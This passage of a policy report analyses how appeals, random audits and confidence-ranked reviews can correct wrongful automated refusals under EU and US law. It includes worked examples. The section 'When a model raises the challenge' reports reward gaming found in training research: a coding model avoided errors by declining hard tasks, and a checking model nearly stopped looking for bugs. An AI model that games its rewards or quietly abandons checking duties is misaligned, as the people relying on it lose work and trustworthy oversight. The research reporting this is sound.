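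A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see. The company therefore can't make that decision itself, but someone refused a €10 contract is unlikely to pursue the matter that far. Regulators can also act on poor explanations. In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not adequately explaining automated credit card refusals to customers who asked.

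Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right to an explanation for many high-risk uses, including decisions about jobs, credit and public benefits. It covers decisions based on a system's output even when a human made the final choice. The person affected can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, but Article 86 does not entitle them to a review. The 2026 Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter, so whether it is also postponed depends on how one reads the amended timetable.

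In Colorado, a company must tell people within 30 days of an adverse decision, without being asked, what role the system played and how to correct data and request a review. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would also have required companies to give specific reasons, rather than simply cite "internal standards", and to name the sources of their data on request. It would also have required them to suspend an adverse outcome, where possible, while they corrected wrong data. This could prevent a tenant from being evicted before the correction is made.

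### Where the law adds a second tier

Under the Digital Services Act, platforms other than small ones must let users complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months after a moderation decision. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform cannot make them solely by automated means. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up, so the process can uncover both wrongful removals and wrongful decisions to leave posts up.

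Users can also take a dispute to a certified out-of-court body, and the text of Article 21 does not require them to complain to the platform first. They pay nothing or a nominal fee. If they win, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. If they lose, they do not have to cover the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith. These rules make it cheap to pursue a good case but do little to deter weak ones. The body normally has 90 days to reach a decision, which is not binding.

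US health insurance law offers a stronger second tier. Under most private plans, patients who lose an internal appeal over a medical judgment can ask for an independent external review, whose decision binds the insurer. State rules may allow a filing fee of up to $25, but the insurer must refund it if the patient wins and waive it in cases of hardship.

Federal rules also limit how many internal appeals an insurer can require. Individual policies can have one, while employer plans can have two before a patient may sue. This limit can determine whether a patient contests a refusal at all. In the earlier example, an internal review has a 10 per cent success rate and a cost of 50. With 200 at stake and a 60 per cent chance before an independent reviewer, contesting is worth 70 if the patient can go directly to that reviewer and 33 if she must go through one internal review first. With two internal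 reviews, it is worth −0.3, so she gives up.

### What the rules leave open

Laws differ widely on how independent the reviewer must be. The GDPR does not require a different person from the one who made the first decision. Federal rules for employer health plans require a reviewer who neither made the first decision nor works under the person who did, and the reviewer must not defer to that decision. Colorado's August draft had a similar requirement "whenever feasible" and would have protected reviewers from management pressure. The department changed the standards for reviewers in October, according to the National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026), so the final rules may not match the August wording.

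The August draft also banned the use of automated decision-making technology to assist in a review. The ban would prevent a second system from repeating the first one's mistake, but it could also exclude useful tools. The assistant that made law students faster and more accurate gave recommendations, so the ban might have covered it. The draft would probably have allowed a tool that only organised the evidence, because Colorado's law does not count such tools as decision-making technology.

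None of the rules in the first table sets a minimum review time per case, but several set deadlines for a reply. The Platform Work Directive allows two weeks, while employer health plans generally have 30 days to reply about care a patient has not yet received. A deadline reduces the harm caused by waiting, but it can also lead an understaffed organisation to examine each case less carefully.

The laws also differ on whether organisations must publish outcomes. Platforms covered by the Digital Services Act must report how many complaints they received, how many decisions they reversed and the median time they took to decide complaints. The GDPR and Colorado's law do not require organisations to publish how many people requested a review or how many succeeded. From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report enforcement actions to the legislature, but that duty expires in 2030.

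Individuals cannot sue under Colorado's law, so its effect depends heavily on the attorney general. The Colorado General Assembly provided $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming the work would need less than half of one full-time employee. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) says in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the attorney general has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objects that this promise is not binding and asks for at least 12 months to comply.

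A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay enforcement further. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, or until about 17 December, to ask a court to block the law. If it does, the attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. More bodies can enforce California's law on dismissals: the state labour commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026).

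## Choosing a review design for a fixed number of reviews

An organisation that meets its legal duties still has to decide how to use its reviewers, and it rarely has enough of them to examine every refusal. Suppose the benefits office in the numerical case can carry out 2,000 reviews a year. It issues 10,000 refusals, of which 1,000 are wrongful, and its reviewers have a detection rate of 0.8. They uphold a refusal when they are unsure, so they create no wrongful grants.

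If the office picks 2,000 refusals at random, about 200 of them will be wrongful and reviewers will correct 160. If it picks the 2,000 refusals its system scored as least certain, and 300 of them are wrongful, reviewers will correct 240. If it reviews only appeals, and all 1,000 wrongly refused people appeal along with 1,000 others, reviewers will correct 800.

Appeals correct far fewer errors when few people use them. If only 100 wrongly refused people and 100 others appeal, reviewers correct 80 errors and have 1,800 reviews left. The office can use these on the 9,800 refusals that nobody appealed, 900 of which are wrongful. Reviewing 1,800 of them at random would correct about 132 more errors. Reviewing the 1,800 least certain ones instead would correct 200, if they contain 250 errors.

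| How the office uses its reviews | Wrongful refusals reviewed | Corrected | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 200 | 160 | 840 |
| 2,000 least certain | 300 | 240 | 760 |
| 2,000 appeals, *a* = 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| 200 appeals, *a* = 0.1 | 100 | 80 | 920 |
| 200 appeals and 1,800 at random | 265 | 212 | 788 |
| 200 appeals and 1,800 least certain | 350 | 280 | 720 |

Appeals alone correct 800 × *a* errors, so they beat random review once participation exceeds 20 per cent. This threshold equals the share of refusals that the office has the capacity to review, because reviewing a fifth of refusals at random finds a fifth of the errors. Appeals beat a review of the least certain refusals only if participation exceeds 30 per cent.

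A mixture also protects people who don't appeal. When the office adds 1,800 random reviews, a wrongly refused person who doesn't appeal has about an 18 per cent chance of a review and a 15 per cent chance of a correction, compared with no chance of either under appeals alone. The office could do the random reviews as a routine check before it sends its letters. This would correct about the same number of errors and spare some people the wait, provided it didn't discourage appeals.

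These figures are based on the assumption that reviewers detect errors equally well in every kind of review, which probably overstates how well random review works. Someone who appeals can submit new evidence, such as a termination letter, but a randomly chosen file contains only what the system already had. If reviewers detect 27 per cent of errors from the file, as in the earlier example of outdated records, 2,000 random reviews correct 54 errors. Appeals then correct more errors than random review once participation exceeds about 7 per cent.

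The comparison also assumes that the office can review every appeal. At the appeal rates from the school admissions experiment, it would receive 6,020 appeals, 710 of them from wrongly refused people. If it had time for only 2,000 and picked them at random, it would correct about 189 errors, hardly more than if it had picked 2,000 at random from all refusals.

The office could instead try to review all 6,020 appeals by spending a third of the time on each. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) describes the same choice for patent offices, courts and journals that receive growing numbers of AI-written submissions. It cites evidence that patent examiners who were promoted, and so had less time per application, searched less and granted more patents, and that those patents were less likely to be valid. More staff would help only for a while. If the workload grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling review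 capacity delays the overload by 2.6 years. Appeals cannot outnumber refusals, but at that rate 200 appeals would still become 2,000 in under nine years.

### Finding the doubtful refusals

To review the least certain refusals, an office needs to measure how certain each one is. Many language models can state how confident they are, but these statements are unreliable. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy on exam questions. Models were generally more accurate when they were more confident, but most were too confident. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated model on text questions, but on questions with images it overstated its accuracy by 10.1 percentage points. The largest gap on questions with images was 59.6 points.

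Overconfidence matters little for choosing cases if they are ranked correctly, because the office only needs to know which refusals are more doubtful than others. Records of past reviews can improve that ranking. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, had a language model decide which drug changes in the histories of 136 cancer patients began a new stage of treatment. Clinicians had already judged the same histories. The researchers simulated how many patients clinicians would have to review before no more than 5 per cent of all patients still had an error.

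| Order in which clinicians review patients | Share of patients they must review |
|---|---|
| Random | 81.9% |
| Lowest confidence stated by the model | 62.2% |
| Lowest confidence based on past reviews | 44.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% |

The method that uses past reviews groups similar decisions and tracks how often clinicians overturned the model in each group. It combines this record with a starting estimate, which counts for as much as four reviewed cases. Suppose the benefits office starts by assuming that 10 per cent of refusals are wrong, and reviewers then reverse 10 of 16 refusals that involve foreign payslips. The estimated error rate for that group becomes

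(10 + 4 × 0.1) / (16 + 4) = 52%

If reviewers reverse none of 16 refusals in another group, the estimate for that group falls to 2 per cent. The office would then send its reviewers more of the refusals with foreign payslips.

This works well when errors cluster. In the cancer data, decisions involving transplants were 8.7 per cent of the total but accounted for 34 per cent of the model's errors. The gain would be smaller in a system whose errors are scattered. The simulation was also small and treated the clinicians' decisions as correct.

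However well it ranks refusals by certainty, an office that reviews only the doubtful ones will miss the errors its system is confident about. In the numerical example, the 2,000 least certain refusals contain 300 errors, but the other 8,000 contain 700. If the system confidently misreads someone's payslip, that person can get the error corrected only by appealing. The office would also overestimate its error rate, because 15 per cent of the refusals it reviews are wrong, compared with 10 per cent of all refusals.

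Reserving some reviews for randomly chosen cases only slightly reduces the number of errors corrected. Suppose the office reviews its 200 appeals, the 1,600 least certain of the other refusals, and 200 of the remaining refusals chosen at random. If the 1,600 contain 225 errors, the office corrects about 273 errors in total, compared with 280 if it had used no random reviews, and it learns what kinds of mistake its system makes when it is confident.

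Other research supports a minimum chance of review for every case. Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, simulated ways of choosing which descriptions of US grants people should read to estimate total spending on research. When poorly calibrated predictions guided the choice, the estimates were worse than when the choice favoured the largest grants. Giving every description a minimum chance of selection reduced this loss but did not remove it.

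The random part has to be large enough to give a useful estimate of the error rate. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes how people checked data that a model had extracted from clinical trial plans. They reviewed the 40 items about which the model was least confident and 24 others chosen at random, and agreed with the model on 35 of the 40 and on all 24. This is reassuring, but with a random sample of only 24, the true error rate among the items outside the 40 could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent.

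### Doubtful cases that a reviewer cannot fix

A fixed number of reviews corrects the most errors when it goes to the refusals where a reviewer is most likely to find one, and these are not always the refusals most likely to be wrong. Suppose 20 per cent of refusals based on old salary records are wrongful, but a reviewer who has only the file can detect a tenth of these errors. Of the refusals based on long documents, 10 per cent are wrongful, and the reviewer can detect nine tenths of those errors. A hundred reviews would correct two errors if used on the first group and nine if used on the second.

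Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested this idea on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. They compared two ways to choose a fifth of the answers for review. When they chose the answers most likely to be wrong, review corrected about 12 per cent of the errors. When they also considered how serious each error was likely to be and how easy it would be to correct, this rose to about 28 per cent, although both methods selected almost the same number of wrong answers.

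The researchers work for a company, and their test used artificial errors and fixed rules about which ones a reviewer could correct. In one run, the second method never selected answers that overstated how widely a finding applied, because these are hard to correct. A benefits office that followed this method strictly might likewise never look at outdated records. It would do better to make those errors easier to correct, for example by asking the applicant for a recent payslip before the review.

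### Reviewing only part of a case

An office can also save effort within each case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, consider decisions that depend on several factors, where an AI system assesses all of them and a human assesses only a few. In the simplest version of their rule, the value of having a human assess a factor is

(effect on the outcome)² × (variation in human judgments that the AI does not predict)

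Suppose an AI system always counts one person too many in an applicant's household. The error is large, but subtracting one corrects it without a human reviewing each case. However, if the system gives nearly everyone the same score for the reliability of their income, while human assessors see big differences, a human should assess that factor, provided it affects the result.

Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and predicted the average score that a paper's reviewers gave it on a ten-point scale.

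| Information used for the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| AI model's own overall score | 1.87 points |
| AI scores for ten aspects, statistically adjusted | about 0.70 points |
| AI scores and human judgments on three aspects | 0.475 points |
| Human judgments on all ten aspects | 0.481 points |

The figures are for GPT-5-mini, and two other models gave similar results. The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper: whether the evidence supports the claims, originality, and significance. Asking humans about the aspects where the AI was most likely to disagree with them was clearly worse.

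The test probably overstates how well the method works, because a language model extracted the judgments from the same reviews whose scores the researchers were trying to predict. The reviewers' past scores, which were the target, may also be wrong. A benefits office that used its past decisions in this way could learn to reproduce its own mistakes.

The rule also leaves out factors that rarely vary. It never selected ethics, because fewer than 4 per cent of reviews mentioned it. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend that humans always assess a list of factors and fully review some randomly chosen cases.

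They make no claim about the time saved, since a reviewer still has to read the paper. Suppose a full review of a benefit refusal takes 14 minutes, with 8 spent reading and 6 assessing ten factors. Assessing only three factors would reduce the total to 9.8 minutes, so the office could do about 2,857 partial reviews in the time it takes to do 2,000 full ones. With cases chosen in the same way, the partial reviews would correct more errors only if the detection rate stayed above 0.56.

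### When a model raises the challenge

A second AI model could also challenge refusals, which would help people who don't appeal. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a process of this kind for training AI systems. One model gives an answer, and a second model flags it if it seems wrong. A judge, who may be a human, reviews every flagged answer and a random share of the unflagged ones. Neither model knows in advance which unflagged answers will be reviewed.

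The random share of reviews maintains the checking model's incentive to look for errors. Suppose the model gains 1 point for each error it catches, and loses 1 for each false alarm and 0.1 for each check. If it cannot distinguish wrong answers from right ones, checking has a positive expected reward only while the first model is right less than 45 per cent of the time, so the incentive to check falls as the first model improves. Random reviews can reveal errors the checking model missed, so the training process can penalise it for not flagging them.

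Suppose the benefits office uses such a model and it flags 1,200 refusals, half of them wrongful. The office reviews every flagged refusal and one in eleven of the other 8,800, for a total of 2,000 reviews. It corrects 480 errors among the flagged refusals and about 29 among the others. If the model flagged nothing, one in eleven refusals would still go to a reviewer, including about 91 wrongful ones.

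The random share also lets the office estimate how many errors the model misses. Each of the 29 corrections in that share stands for 11 errors, or about 320 in total. Adding the other 480 corrections gives about 800, the number of errors reviewers would have found if they had examined every refusal. This is below the true figure of 1,000 because reviewers miss a fifth of the errors in the cases they review. Without this weighting, the office might conclude from 509 corrections in 2,000 reviews that a quarter of its refusals were wrong. A smaller random share would use fewer reviews but make the estimate less precise.

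Agarwal, Lin and colleagues have not tested this process. In their experiments, one copy of a small coding model wrote programs and another wrote tests to expose bugs. Running the programs showed which were correct, so the experiments needed neither a judge nor random reviews. When the researchers adjusted the rewards during training, the share of tasks on which the first copy gave a wrong program fell from 61.9 to 28.6 per cent. With the other training methods, it stayed at around 60 per cent.

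The model improved partly by declining difficult tasks. It also solved fewer tasks overall than one alternative on a separate set of programming problems, and the researchers trained each version only once. The result most relevant to review design comes from a version with fixed rewards. Partway through training, its checking model had almost entirely stopped looking for bugs, declining to write a test 99.7 per cent of the time. The researchers think the reward for checking had become too small once correct programs were common.

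Fatigue and fear of retaliation do not deter a model from raising challenges. But like an AI system that reviews appeals, it has access only to the file and may share the first system's weaknesses, so the office would still need appeals and random reviews.

### Spending the money on a better first decision

The office could instead use part of its review budget to prevent errors. Suppose one in ten wrongly refused people appeal, and the office still reviews those 200 appeals but spends the money for the other 1,800 reviews on more recent salary data. If the new data prevents 144 wrongful refusals, slightly fewer errors remain than after 1,800 random reviews. It would have to prevent 218 to do better than reviewing the least certain refusals.

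Prevention is less likely to be the better use of the budget when everyone appeals. If the office spent its entire budget on better data, it would have to prevent more than 800 of the 1,000 errors to do better than it would by reviewing appeals.

Shavell's point that appeals cost less than more thorough first decisions is weaker for an algorithm, because the office can correct a programming fault once and benefit in every later case. A repair that costs as much as one year's reviews and prevents 100 errors a year could be better than reviews that correct 212 errors in one year. The repair also saves people the trouble of appealing. But the office has to check that the repair does not produce more wrongful grants, and it can repair only the faults it knows about. Appeals and random reviews help it find others.

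### The order of decisions

The office can work through these choices in the following order, after setting aside any reviews that the law requires.

1. **Measure errors by audit.** The office can divide refusals into bands by the system's confidence, draw a random sample from each band and weight the results by the size of the band. In Choi and colleagues' simulations with 200 human-checked answers, the typical error in estimating a model's accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when larger bands had larger samples, but 4.6 points when every band had the same number. Using a second model to replace most of the human checks seldom helped. Even under favourable assumptions, it reduced the human work for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on text questions and for none on questions with images.

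2. **Estimate participation.** The audit shows how many of the wrongly refused people appealed. The office should compare this with the share of refusals it can afford to review, which is 20 per cent here. If participation is lower because people don't know about appeals or expect to lose, clearer letters may correct more errors than any change in how the office selects cases.

3. **Measure detection.** The office should give reviewers files with known errors and measure the detection rate separately for cases with and without new evidence. If the rate without new evidence is very low, reviewers should contact applicants before the office pays for more random reviews.

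4. **Choose the mixture.** Appeals normally come first, because they contain the highest share of errors and people are waiting for an answer. The office can divide the remaining reviews between doubtful refusals and a random sample, and compare the expected corrections with what the same money could prevent.

5. **Decide on a further tier.** Besides checking that the tier would correct more errors than it creates and would not deter first appeals, the office should ask what else the reviews could do. If one in ten wrongly refused people appeal, only 20 of them lose, so even a perfect second appeal could correct no more than 20 errors. About 300 random reviews of unappealed refusals would correct 22. If everyone appeals, a second appeal could correct up to 200 errors, and random reviews of unappealed refusals would find none.

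6. **Set the figures that would trigger a change.** The office should write these down before it sees the results. For example, it could promise to redesign its letters if participation falls below 20 per cent, retrain reviewers if detection falls below 0.7, and add a preliminary look if appeals exceed 2,000.

### Two different systems

The best mixture also depends on how much is at stake in each case. If *e* is the probability that a refusal is wrong and *r* is the cost of a review, the review is worth its cost when

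*e* × *q* × *d* > *r*

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for checking data that software has read from documents and concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every kind of error.

Suppose a delivery platform closes 400 drivers' accounts a year, 40 of them wrongly. A closure costs the driver 10,000, and a review costs 40. If reviews detect 80 per cent of wrongful closures, a review is worthwhile when the chance that the closure is wrong exceeds 0.5 per cent. The platform should therefore review every closure before it takes effect, which would cost 16,000 a year.

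If this routine check catches half of the errors, 20 remain. If 80 per cent of the affected drivers then appeal and reviewers detect 80 per cent of the errors, about 13 more drivers get their accounts back and the other seven lose 10,000 each. An independent second appeal could be worthwhile even if it costs several times as much as the first review. With so few cases, the platform should combine several years of data to estimate participation, and treat even one reversal as a reason to look for similar cases.

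An online shop that refuses a million refunds a year, each worth 10, needs a different design. Suppose 5 per cent of its refusals are wrongful and a quick review costs 2. A random review would recover 0.40 for customers on average, a fifth of its cost. Reviewing an appeal is worthwhile only if the customer has more than a 25 per cent chance of being right. The shop should offer a free appeal that takes seconds, and will seldom have reason to add a second one.

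The shop should still audit a random sample, because one fault can affect many customers. If a single fault causes 10,000 of the wrongful refusals, a sample of 1,000, which costs 2,000 to review, will include about ten of them. The shop could then correct the fault and refund a total of 100,000 to everyone affected, including customers who never appealed. It could decide in advance to search for every affected customer if one audit finds five errors with the same cause.
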